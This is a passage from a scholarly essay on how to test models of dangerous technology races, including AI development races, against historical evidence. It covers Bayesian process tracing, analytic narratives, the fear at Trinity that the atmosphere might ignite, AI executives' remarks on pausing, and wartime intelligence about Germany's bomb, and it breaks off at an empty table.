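The method's weak point is that nobody has a procedure for choosing the probabilities. The memo's probability under the bureaucratic explanation could be put at 0.2 or 0.4, and at 0.4 the odds would be only 3 to 2. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge this problem. They warn that when evidence points in different directions, small changes in such guesses can reverse the conclusion. They also warn that their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which covered that case and three others. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) repeats a reply he heard from Humphreys, that researchers were already making these judgements and the Bayesian form makes them visible. That seems right, and for races the main benefit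 may be that researchers have to name an alternative explanation and ask what it predicts. Modellers have usually cited historical cases without naming an alternative.

### What a second case adds

*Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2015) provides a framework for combining evidence from inside a case with comparison across cases. One of its examples shows how much two cases can establish under favourable assumptions. In the example, half of all authoritarian regimes suffer an economic crisis purely by chance. A researcher considers two hypotheses equally likely. One is that every regime falls if it has a crisis and survives if it doesn't. The other is that crises make no difference, because half of all regimes would fall and half would survive with or without one. The researcher draws two regimes at random and finds that one had a crisis and fell, while the other had no crisis and survived.

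This pair of results has a probability of 1/2 under the first proposition and 1/8 under the second, so even odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the first. The same arithmetic would apply to two weapons programmes, one with a close rival and a skipped safety check and the other with neither, provided that chance had decided which programme had the close rival.

Chance rarely decides how close rivals are. Suppose that war brings rivals close together and also makes governments careless, and that half of all programmes take place in wartime. Then two cases, one careless programme with a close rival and one careful programme without one, have a probability of 1/2 even if closeness has no effect, so observing them doesn't change the odds that closeness causes carelessness. The historian would have to re-examine the cases to find out whether managers in the careless programme were responding to the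 rival or to the war.

### Joining a model to one history

*Analytic Narratives* (1998), by Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast, proposed a way to draw conclusions from a handful of cases using formal models. Levi and Weingast describe the steps in *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies* (2022). The researcher first uses the history to identify the main actors, what they wanted, what choices they had and in what order. The researcher then builds a model of their interaction, usually a game, works out how behaviour in it should shift when some outside condition changes, and looks for those shifts in the historical record.

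Weingast's chapter on the American Civil War explains the long peace between North and South by a "balance rule", under which free and slave states joined the Union in pairs so that each side kept a veto over national policy. The rule broke down in the 1850s. Nobody can rerun that history, and Levi and Weingast accept that the main claim can't be tested directly, but they argue that researchers can check a model's other implications. The race for the first atomic bomb was also a unique event, and *Analytic Narratives Revisited* (2000), by Bates and colleagues, defends analytic narratives on the ground that such events are too important to leave aside.

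Jon Elster, a philosopher and social theorist who had written extensively about the limits of rational choice, attacked the book as too ambitious in *Rational Choice History* (2000). In his view, the authors often attributed to historical actors the motives and beliefs that the models needed, without showing that the actors had them. They also treated groups as single persons and neglected passion and confusion. The five authors replied that every account of strategic behaviour makes assumptions about aims and beliefs, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so critics can check them against the historical record. The five also revise a model when the history contradicts it.

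Race models show why both sides have a point. In the simplest race model, a historian who knows that the gap is 0.3 can still account for any level of safety from 0.3 to 1 by choosing a suitable level of enmity. A historian who infers high enmity from the leader's carelessness and then uses it to explain that carelessness is reasoning in a circle, which is the kind of thing Elster objected to. The historian can avoid this by establishing enmity from other evidence, such as what officials expected to follow from a rival's victory, before looking at the safety record. Revising the model creates a similar problem. The revision may well improve the explanation, but the evidence that prompted it can't then serve as an independent test of the revised model.

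The political scientist Daniel Carpenter raised a different worry, about histories in which several causes occur together, such as a war and a depression. Levi and Weingast answer that this troubles every method, and that a model can at least indicate what would have happened if only one of the causes had occurred. Carpenter also complained that the approach leaves little room for contingency. Levi and Weingast reply that games often have several equilibria, so the same conditions can lead to different outcomes. This may be an advantage when explaining an event, but it makes a model harder to test. For example, neither a careful race nor a reckless one would refute Polborn's model.

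### Whether models are the sort of thing one tests

The political scientists Kevin Clarke and David Primo think that testing models against history is a mistake. In *Modernizing Political Science* (2007), they argue that researchers should judge a model by its usefulness for a particular purpose and not only by the accuracy of its predictions. They object to testing on logical grounds. If a model's assumptions are true, whatever follows from them is also true, so there is nothing left to test. If some of the assumptions are false, a correct prediction doesn't make them true, and a failed one only confirms that something was false, which everyone already knew. Scholars routinely treat states as unitary actors, for example, while knowing that they are not, as Clarke and Primo observe in *The Modeling Enterprise in International Relations*.

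They compare models to maps. A map leaves most things out and distorts others, and people judge it by whether it gets them where they are going. James Johnson, also at Rochester, reaches a related conclusion in *Models-As-Fables*. He argues that formal models work more like fables, and that political scientists don't actually use them to generate hypotheses for testing, although they say they do.

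Clarke and Primo are right that historical evidence can't refute a theorem, such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's proof that a smaller gap lowers safety in their model. But modellers also claim that the model describes some actual race well enough to explain what a laggard did or to advise a government, and that claim can be false. The comparison with maps supports this, because a map of an underground railway can get every distance wrong and still be useful, but passengers will get off at the wrong stop if it shows the stations in the wrong order. If a government wants to know whether publishing its capabilities would make a rival more careful, a model that gets the direction of that effect wrong fails by Clarke and Primo's own standard of usefulness.

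In *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models* (2017), Peter Lorentzen, Taylor Fravel and Jack Paine propose using process tracing to find out whether a model's mechanism was at work in a case, instead of checking only whether the outcome fits. The outcome alone is often weak evidence, because many mechanisms can produce it. For the invented safety check, the mechanism of the race models might be divided as follows.

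| Step in the mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The managers believed they had a rival | Reports about the rival reached them before the decision | The first report arrived afterwards |
| They expected the check to cost time | Schedules drawn up with and without the check | The check could have run alongside other work |
| They expected delay to hurt their chances | Officials compared their own finishing date with the rival's | Officials thought the rival was years behind |
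| They skipped the check for that reason | They restored such checks when the rival fell back | They went on skipping them after the rival gave up |

The evidence in the last row best separates the explanations because, under the bureaucratic explanation, managers have no reason to change course when a rival drops out. It also comes closest to a comparative prediction, since one condition changes within a single programme. A historian would still have to check that the ministry had not relaxed its deadline in the month the rival dropped out.

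A case can fail at one of these steps without discrediting the model everywhere. If officials thought the rival was years behind, they saw a large gap, and the model would have predicted a careful leader. The skipped check would then count against the model's account of this programme, but it would not be evidence about whether a small gap makes leaders careless.

### Threats that nobody had to carry out

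Some of the behaviour that matters most in these models never happens. Levi and Weingast recall a game from the 1998 book in which a country keeps a large and expensive army and its opponent does not attack. The army may have deterred the opponent, or the opponent may never have wanted to attack, in which case the money was wasted. Both explanations fit the visible facts, so to decide between them the researcher has to find out what the opponent believed would follow an attack.

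Race models raise the same difficulty. In the simplest one, the leader cuts precautions just enough to make overtaking unprofitable, so the laggard doesn't try. A historian would see the leader cutting corners when no challenge came, and might blame panic or poor management. The model's explanation depends on what the laggard would have done if the leader had slowed down. The best evidence of that would be in the laggard's files, such as a plan to speed up if the leader paused.

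Political scientists have argued over a similar problem for three decades. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon proposed that leaders who make public threats and then back down suffer politically at home, an effect he called audience costs. A leader who would suffer heavily has reason not to bluff, so an opponent should take their public threats more seriously. Fearon suggested that this gives democracies an advantage in a crisis.

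Checking whether voters punished leaders who backed down would understate audience costs, as Kenneth Schultz explained in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001). Suppose ten leaders would lose office if they backed down and ten would lose only a few points in the polls. The first ten avoid public threats or carry them out. Some of the second ten bluff, and a few of them back down. A historian who collects every retreat will find only mild punishments and conclude that audience costs are small, although half of the leaders would have lost office by backing down.

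In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers. He asked whether leaders had used public threats to commit themselves, and whether their opponents had noticed and given way for that reason. He found little sign that the mechanism had mattered in any of them. If audience costs had been decisive, someone on the other side should have mentioned them. This method partly avoids Schultz's problem because it relies on what people discussed during the crisis, not on punishments afterwards.

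The answer is still incomplete, because officials may not write down what they take for granted. And if a public threat is so convincing that the opponent gives in at once, there may be no crisis for a historian to study. But Trachtenberg's results still challenge Fearon's theory, because its defenders now have to say where evidence of the mechanism should appear if not in the records of the people it was supposed to influence. Someone who believes that a laggard's threat to catch up made a leader careless also has to say where evidence of that effect should appear.

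### Races that never began

A list of races omits every occasion on which competitors could have raced and didn't. These occasions are easy to overlook, because a programme that officials considered for six months and then dropped leaves few records and is rarely commemorated. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the history and future of technology, challenged the assumption that people always build a technology if it is valuable enough. Her counterexamples include human cloning and geoengineering. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology governance, makes the related argument that states and scientists have held back from technologies more often than people tend to remember.

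One well-documented example comes from genetics. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the RAND research institute, describes how leading scientists in the 1970s voluntarily halted certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared that altered microbes might cause cancer. Academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975, about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research could resume under restrictions. The laboratories were competitors, but one that came second would have lost little more than prestige, so their enmity, in the terms of the race models, was low.

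Leaving out such cases shrinks the sample and can also bias it. Suppose competitors enter a race either because they are bitter rivals or because they think the technology is harmless. Friendly competitors will then race mostly when they think the technology is harmless, and so take few precautions. A historian who compares their races with those between bitter rivals may find equal carelessness in both and conclude that enmity has no effect, even though low enmity may have had a large effect by keeping friendly competitors out of races they thought dangerous.

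Even if a sample built from Ord's dates for nuclear weapons and missiles included every country that followed the first, it would still count only the states that went ahead and exclude most of those that had the choice. Vermeer reports that dozens of states could have built or acquired nuclear weapons but only ten did. President Kennedy had predicted there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s.

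A list of abandoned technologies has the opposite fault from a list of races, because it includes only cases of restraint. It can refute the claim that restraint never happens, which is what Grace wanted, but it can't show how often restraint happens or under what conditions. To find that out, a researcher would need to list occasions when at least two competitors had the means and some reason to pursue a dangerous technology, then record which of them led to a race. The researcher would also have to decide what counts as having the means. Quietly dropped programmes would still be easy to miss, though less so than in a list that begins with races.

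### Analogies

Vermeer, by contrast, mainly asked what the governance of four older technologies could teach people who want to govern artificial intelligence. He chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, mostly because influential people were already recommending their governance as models, but also because the four differ from one another. He then compared them on characteristics he thought were relevant to governance.

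| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe it at the time of the Asilomar meeting. Vermeer concludes that artificial intelligence partly resembles all four technologies but matches none of them, and that the right precedent depends on how it develops. If it turns out to be dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear governance may be a useful guide. If artificial intelligence poses little risk, the internet may be. If it is dangerous and cheap, he prefers the example of genetic engineering and warns against that of encryption.

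This is reasoning by analogy, which starts with a new case and looks for old ones that resemble it. Choosing precedents that people already cite makes sense for this purpose, because policymakers need to examine those comparisons, but it would be a serious flaw in a test, because popular precedents are a biased sample. Vermeer's conclusion is also hard to contradict, since he offers a different precedent for each way events might go. He is modest about it, and quotes Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

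An analogy can still suggest a hypothesis to test. Vermeer argues that governments find it much harder to control knowledge and software than physical things. Encryption is the only one of the four technologies without physical assets to control, and American export restrictions failed to stop its spread. But he also attributes the failure to the collapse of an earlier consensus between government and industry. We can't separate the two explanations using the table, because every pair of technologies in it differs on at least two of the four characteristics, so no pair isolates the effect of one.

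The best comparison in Vermeer's material is between two episodes within genetic engineering. The pause of the 1970s held. After scientists developed a precise tool for editing genes, some of them called for a pause on altering human embryos in ways that descendants would inherit, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Both kinds of work involved physical material that authorities could monitor, so a lack of material to control can't explain why only the first pause held. But by the second episode, more people also had a stake in the research, commercial interests had grown, and the dispute had moved from laboratory safety to ethics. The scientist also broke Chinese regulations and later received a three-year prison sentence, so he was hardly racing on a state's behalf. To find out whether competition mattered, a historian would have to learn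 why he did it, and in particular whether he expected someone else to do it first.

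## Records of what the racers believed about the danger

In the race models, a competitor knows exactly how much danger each missing precaution adds, and it takes fewer precautions when the better chance of winning is worth the greater chance of disaster. Real competitors had to guess at the danger, so a government that hurried to build a dangerous weapon may have accepted a large risk to win, or it may not have believed there was any risk. The models describe only the first kind of government, so a historian testing them needs to know which kind it was.

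### What a choice reveals about belief

The obvious approach is to infer the belief from the choice. Suppose a competitor races whenever

gain in chance of winning × value of winning > added chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe.

If racing raises a competitor's chance of winning by 0.3, and winning is worth 10, the expected benefit of racing is 3. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, the competitor will race as long as it believes that racing adds less than 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent, to the chance of catastrophe. A historian who sees it race learns only that it believed the added risk was below 0.3 percent, not whether it believed the risk was 0.2 percent or zero. If winning is worth 100, the limit rises to 3 percent.

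Historians rarely know how much a competitor valued winning. A government that put the added risk at 2 percent and valued winning at 100 would make the same choice as one that put the risk at 0.1 percent and valued winning at 10. This is the identification problem again. The value of winning here means how much a competitor prefers its own victory to its rival's, so the ratio of that value to the loss corresponds roughly to enmity in the race models. Values of 10 and 100 correspond to enmities of about 0.01 and 0.1.

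A decision not to race sets a lower limit on the risk a competitor believed it faced. If the same competitor stays out when winning is worth 10 and races when it is worth 100, its believed risk must lie between 0.3 and 3 percent, provided that this belief and everything else in the formula stayed the same. The gain in the chance of winning also depends on belief, because it depends on how far the competitor thinks its rival has got.

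Germany's wartime uranium project shows that a country can have reasons to hold back other than fear of catastrophe. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the armaments minister Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 whether a chain reaction might go on indefinitely, and got no clear answer. Speer later wrote that Hitler disliked the idea of the earth turning into a glowing star. But the German physicists also doubted that they could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and that was reason enough not to try very hard. Under the formula, restraint is the better choice at nearly any level of believed risk when racing adds almost nothing to the chance of winning.

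### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Historians need a record of what people thought the risk was. The best-documented case is the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and keep the reaction going. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who headed the plutonium work in Chicago and was on holiday in Michigan. According to Nautilus, the two men decided to have the risk calculated but to continue the work in the meantime, because Germany might be building a bomb too.

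Fusion can spread through the air only if it heats each new region faster than that region loses energy. Hot air loses energy mainly as X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, made the first estimate and found ignition extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski then made a more thorough calculation, which he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out in a classified report in August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei and chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to the temperatures where the margin was small.

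Bethe (1946) had given the public a simpler argument that March, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. An atomic bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees. The centre of the sun is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the most important fusion reactions take millions of years.

The main statements about the danger come from different dates and served different purposes.

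| Date | Record | Purpose | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Teller's question at Berkeley | To check for a side effect of the bomb | Ignition might be possible |
| March 1946 | Bethe's article | To answer public fears before the US Navy's bomb tests | "safe by enormous margins" |
| August 1946 | Report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller | To assess existing and larger bombs | Unreasonable to expect ignition, but more research desirable |
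| 1956 | Compton's memoir | To give his own account of the project | Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending humanity |
| 1959 | Magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton | To interest the readers of a Sunday supplement | Slightly less than three in a million |
| 1976 | Bethe's letter to the *Bulletin* | To rebut an alarming article | "simply impossible" |

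These accounts report Teller's question only as people described it later, and the other five statements all date from after the first test, in July 1945. By then everyone knew the atmosphere had not caught fire. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which would be much better evidence of what the physicists believed before the test, but they did not publish it.

### What people believed before the test

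The 1946 report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller is the best of the later documents, because they were not trying to persuade the public. It remained secret until 1973. But Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report gives no estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and nobody could calculate one from its results. The three physicists found that the reaction would not spread even under very pessimistic assumptions. Their remaining doubts were about the argument itself. They conceded that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and that their reasoning was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. The formula needs a single number, but the physicists had a reassuring calculation and a vague worry that it might have missed something.

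Wiescher and Langanke conclude that physicists could not rule out igniting the atmosphere in 1945 because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make those measurements, without telling the experimenters the reason for them. By then the United States was planning underwater tests and hydrogen bombs up to a thousand times as powerful as the first bomb, so the accelerator is better evidence of concern about those than about the first test.

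The only number for the chance of catastrophe comes from Buck's article. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance was greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about it, and Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

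It isn't certain that Compton gave Buck the figure. Kent thinks he probably did, because he never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with the future of humanity. But Compton died in 1962, three years after the article appeared, and Kent notes that it caused no controversy, so perhaps nobody asked him about it. According to Nautilus, many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat his memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. Later retellings also changed the figure. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

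Even if the figure of three in a million is genuine and was Compton's real limit, historians could still argue about whether he was careful or reckless. If the bomb raised the chance of winning the war by 0.3, that limit implies he considered the end of the world 100,000 times as bad as losing to Germany, which sounds cautious. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the war was causing. But if one counts the people who would never be born, using Kent's rough figure of 10^17 future lives, it amounts to 300 billion expected deaths.

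The figure of three in a million also conflicts with Compton's memoir. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes him as recalling that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending humanity. Taken literally, that rules out any risk at all, but he may only have been stressing that he took the danger seriously. He was writing eleven years after Hiroshima and had helped to build the bomb, so he had good reason to present himself as someone who would have stopped it.

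Bethe's recollections are inconsistent. In testimony to the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee, as quoted in Time, he called ignition "extremely unlikely". In 1976 he wrote that it was impossible and that probabilities were irrelevant. In 1982 he said that he hadn't believed in it from the first minute. In 1991 he told Horgan that the idea was "absolute nonsense", though he also recalled that it had caused great excitement and that he had sat down to work it out. In a later retelling by Los Alamos National Laboratory, he came back after an hour and said "rubbish".

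Some of this growing confidence was justified, because the evidence had improved. Measurements in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. After a 1975 article revived the fear, Batzel (1975) replied on behalf of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which he directed, in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. His staff had simulated a 375-megaton explosion, using a fusion rate for nitrogen well above what seemed physically plausible. In the simulation, the reactions in the air added less than 2.5 percent to the explosion's energy before they stopped. This is good evidence that the danger was never real, but it can't show what anyone thought in 1945, and people who later learned that the fear was baseless may easily have come to believe they had always known it.

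Bethe also had a reputation to defend, because he had headed the division whose calculations the project relied on. He would probably have denied that there had been serious doubt even if others had felt it, so in Fairfield and Charman's terms his denial does little to change the odds that such doubt existed. He also remembered dates poorly, guessing that Compton had given the interview in 1947 or 1948, more than ten years too early. Interviews with former Soviet officials have the same weaknesses.

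One of Bethe's remarks to Horgan is more useful because it doesn't make the project look good. He said that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones, and that this was why the fear had stayed in Compton's mind. If Bethe was right, one of the project's leaders let it go ahead without having seen the reasons for thinking it safe, and Buck was wrong to write that calculations had satisfied Compton. But it is unclear how Bethe knew what Compton had read.

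Accounts of Teller's view also conflict. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that he privately urged the government to delay the bomb so that physicists could do more calculations and tests, and that he remained worried until after the first explosion. Bethe recalled that Teller had been convinced very quickly. The evidence closest to the test is a letter Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945. He ruled out any possibility that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and added that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. This suggests he still had a small doubt in July. However, Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb when he wrote the letter, and describing the first test as riskier made the hydrogen bomb look safer.

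Shortly before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe thought he was trying to relieve the tension. James Conant, a senior administrator who was watching, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he had expected, he first thought the atmosphere had ignited, as people had joked it might a few minutes earlier. The idea was still on people's minds, but these accounts don't show how likely they thought it was.

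The records make it likely that the physicists who did the calculations considered ignition close to impossible, and that some of the people above them were less sure. Only Buck's story about Compton's limit describes anyone asking for a probability before the test. If nobody else asked, we can infer almost nothing about what people believed from the lack of a figure from that time.

### Whether competition changed the choice

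Compton and Oppenheimer's decision to continue the research in 1942 could not ignite anything, because the first bomb was still three years away, though the decision is often described as a gamble. They could keep working while others did the calculations, and there is no sign that the calculations delayed the project. Fear of Germany may well have strengthened their resolve, but at that point they did not have to give up any safety for speed.

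In July 1945, the project made the crucial choice to test a bomb before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton recalled in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 that more experiments were needed. The episode would be a good example of what the models describe if a historian could show that the project had put off those experiments for fear of losing to Germany.

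Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the project favoured development over safety partly because the government was unsure how far Germany had got. Their evidence is Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. They say he wrote this to President Roosevelt, but they cite a Newsweek article from 1947, two years after Roosevelt's death. By then Einstein knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki and had reason to explain away his part in it. He had encouraged the government to start the research but did not work at Los Alamos, so his remark is not evidence of why the physicists there left nitrogen unmeasured.

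Germany's surrender in May 1945, about ten weeks before the explosion, provides something closer to a test. If fear of a German bomb had been the only reason for leaving out the measurements, the project could then have stopped to make them. It went ahead, as one would expect if the physicists considered the question settled. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and the project's managers had spent an enormous amount of money and wanted a result. Either the war or the managers' desire for a result could also explain why nobody waited, so the fact that the project went ahead does not show that competition with Germany was unimportant.

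To settle the matter, a historian would need to find a record of someone proposing the measurements and being refused because there was no time. Without such a record, the episode is weak support for the claim that competition made the Americans accept a greater risk of destroying the world. Most of the people best placed to judge that risk seem to have thought it was very small.

### Public statements by AI developers

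The heads of today's leading AI companies often talk about catastrophe in public. Their statements are dated, so historians won't have to rely on the executives' memories decades later. Fudenberg and Koh begin their paper with an example from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get.

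Taken at face value, the answers seem to reveal what the racers believed about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm whose rival has stopped for good also stops once the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the rate at which its profits would grow if it carried on. If carrying on alone would raise profits by 10 percent a year, a firm that preferred to stop must believe the risk of disaster is at least 10 percent a year. Willingness to stop would therefore put a lower limit on how much danger a firm believed there was, which racing alone can't do because it sets only an upper limit.

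But Amodei's remark also fits a weaker preference for everyone pausing over everyone racing. When all the companies advance together, none gains much on the others, so even a modest fear of disaster could make a joint pause attractive. A company could sincerely hold that preference and still keep going if the others stopped, because it would then be gaining on them.

A competitor's public statement may also be insincere, because rivals hear it and may act on it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits fall as its rival's technology advances, so every firm gains if it can persuade its rival to stop, even if it has no intention of stopping itself. Suppose that a company willing to pause would express support for a joint pause with probability 0.9, and an unwilling one with probability 0.8. Hearing such a statement would then raise the odds that the company is willing from even to only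 9 to 8.

A sincere company has reason to make the same statement, because its rivals may be unsure whether it would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium of their model ends in disaster, while if trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A believable promise to stop could therefore make the race safer, but such a promise is hard to make because insincere firms can say the same thing. Executives also have lawmakers, customers and staff in mind. They may stress the danger because they want rules that would also bind competitors, or play it down because they want to avoid rules altogether.

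Actions are harder to fake when they require a sacrifice. If a company delayed training its next model for a few weeks without an agreement that its rivals would wait too, the delay would be better evidence of concern than a remark at a conference, because the company could lose some of its lead.

How much a delay must reduce the danger to be worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the company's chance of winning. Suppose it lowers that chance by 0.01, and the company values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at -1,000. If safety is its only motive, the company will delay only if it believes this would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If it expects to lose no ground, even the slightest worry would be enough. A delay can have other benefits, such as better protection against theft of the model. And a company that wants rules for all the leading developers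 can argue for them more convincingly once it has slowed down itself.

Private documents from before such a decision would be more informative, especially estimates of the danger that staff did not expect outsiders to read. Even those could be slanted, since staff have reason to overstate the danger if they want a delay and understate it if they want to go ahead. The most useful evidence would be two estimates by the same people, one made when a rival was close behind and one when it was not, along with a record of what the company did each time. If the estimates matched but the company took less care when the rival was close, a change in beliefs about the danger could not explain the difference.

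## Opened archives and what rivals knew about each other

Competitors have to judge both their rivals and the danger of the technology, and historians have much better records of how they judged their rivals. Intelligence agencies write dated reports estimating what a rival has and how soon it will have more. If the rival's own records open later, historians can compare these estimates with the facts.

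Comparing opened archives with what rivals knew at the time has persuaded some people that in two famous races, the United States' rival wasn't racing. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt an industrial bomb programme, and the Soviet Union decided in about 1958 not to deploy many of its first intercontinental missiles. American leaders hurried because they learned of each decision only years later.

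The simplest race model shows how much such a mistake could matter. Suppose that the better performer always wins, that enmity is 0.9, and that one competitor is ahead by 0.9. If it knows this, it takes full precautions and there is no disaster. If it wrongly believes that it is 0.3 behind, it chooses a laggard's safety level, 0.03 in this case, and wins with a 97 percent chance of disaster. The models do not cover mistaken beliefs, so a historian who put the true gap into one would expect the leader to be careful when it may have been reckless.

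### The German bomb

Houghton, in a dissertation on American scientific intelligence, writes that American officials believed the German atomic project was well ahead of their own until they learned otherwise in 1944. The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it difficult to imagine the US government spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project.

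Accounts differ on when, and how completely, Germany gave up on a bomb. In late 1941 Army Ordnance, which ran the uranium research, concluded that the work could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Speer that a bomb would come too late. Time's *Heisenberg's War* dates the end of serious work to that conversation, while the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* dates the loss of confidence in a bomb to the end of 1942. Walker describes a project that gained political support in 1942. Heisenberg argued that Germany had to continue because the Americans were probably working on the same thing, and Speer backed him. Germany continued the research but never built the factories a bomb would have required.

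Walker considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942. The claim that Germany wasn't racing is therefore misleading for October 1941, when President Roosevelt approved the American programme, but fair for the later years, when the Americans spent most of the money. By the end of the war the Germans had neither separated uranium isotopes nor built a working reactor. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the reasons.

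The best evidence of what the German scientists thought comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British interned ten of them in 1945 and recorded them through hidden microphones. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. He then said that in the spring of 1942 the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said the group had been convinced that nobody could finish a bomb during the war.

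Weizsäcker also offered a more flattering explanation, that the physicists had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, told him he didn't believe it, and another of the ten called it absurd. Memoirs written decades later would give only the finished story, but the recordings preserve the scientists' arguments as they worked it out. Even so, the scientists were recalling a decision made three years earlier, and they had just learned how far the Americans had surpassed them. Some scholars still maintain that the scientists, and even Army Ordnance, deliberately held back. Whether they did matters for understanding what Germany wanted, but either way the Americans had no close rival after 1942.

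The Allies may have had an early hint that Germany would not build a bomb. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), Paul Rosbaud, an informant for British intelligence, heard this in Berlin in June 1942, but the news was not shared with the Americans. This is a popular account, and even if the report was correct, the British could not have known from it whether Germany would stick to its decision.

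General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, sent a team called the Alsos Mission to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got, and it found firm evidence. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, wrote years later that papers the team found in Strasbourg in November 1944 proved that Germany had no atomic weapons. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as saying that this was eight months before the first American test. His superiors may have needed longer to be convinced, and most of the scientists at Los Alamos had not read the papers. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist there, concluded in late 1944 that there was no German bomb and left the project. No other scientist resigned for that reason.

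These dates allow a better test than Germany's surrender does. If the managers of the Manhattan Project were taking risks because they feared Germany, they had no reason to become more careful in mid-1942, when Germany actually fell behind, but they had one after November 1944, when the Americans came to believe it had. A historian could look for precautions restored that winter. The war with Japan was still going on, so the end of the fighting could not explain such a change. If nothing changed, the historian would have to find out which managers knew about the Strasbourg papers before concluding that fear of Germany had stopped mattering.

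Newspapers from August 1945 are a poor substitute for archival records. Nuclear Secrecy's *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) describes how the Manhattan Project's public relations staff played up the race with Germany after Hiroshima, partly because it made a good story. German knowledge of the American project is harder to establish. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found little published on the question. He warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence of ignorance, because officials could have received reports and disbelieved them.

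### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October, Americans began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have many more ICBMs than the United States. The US intelligence services disagreed about how large the gap would be. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, recorded their forecasts of the previous year. In September 1961 they replaced those forecasts with a new joint estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), from which the Air Force dissented.

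| Source and date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
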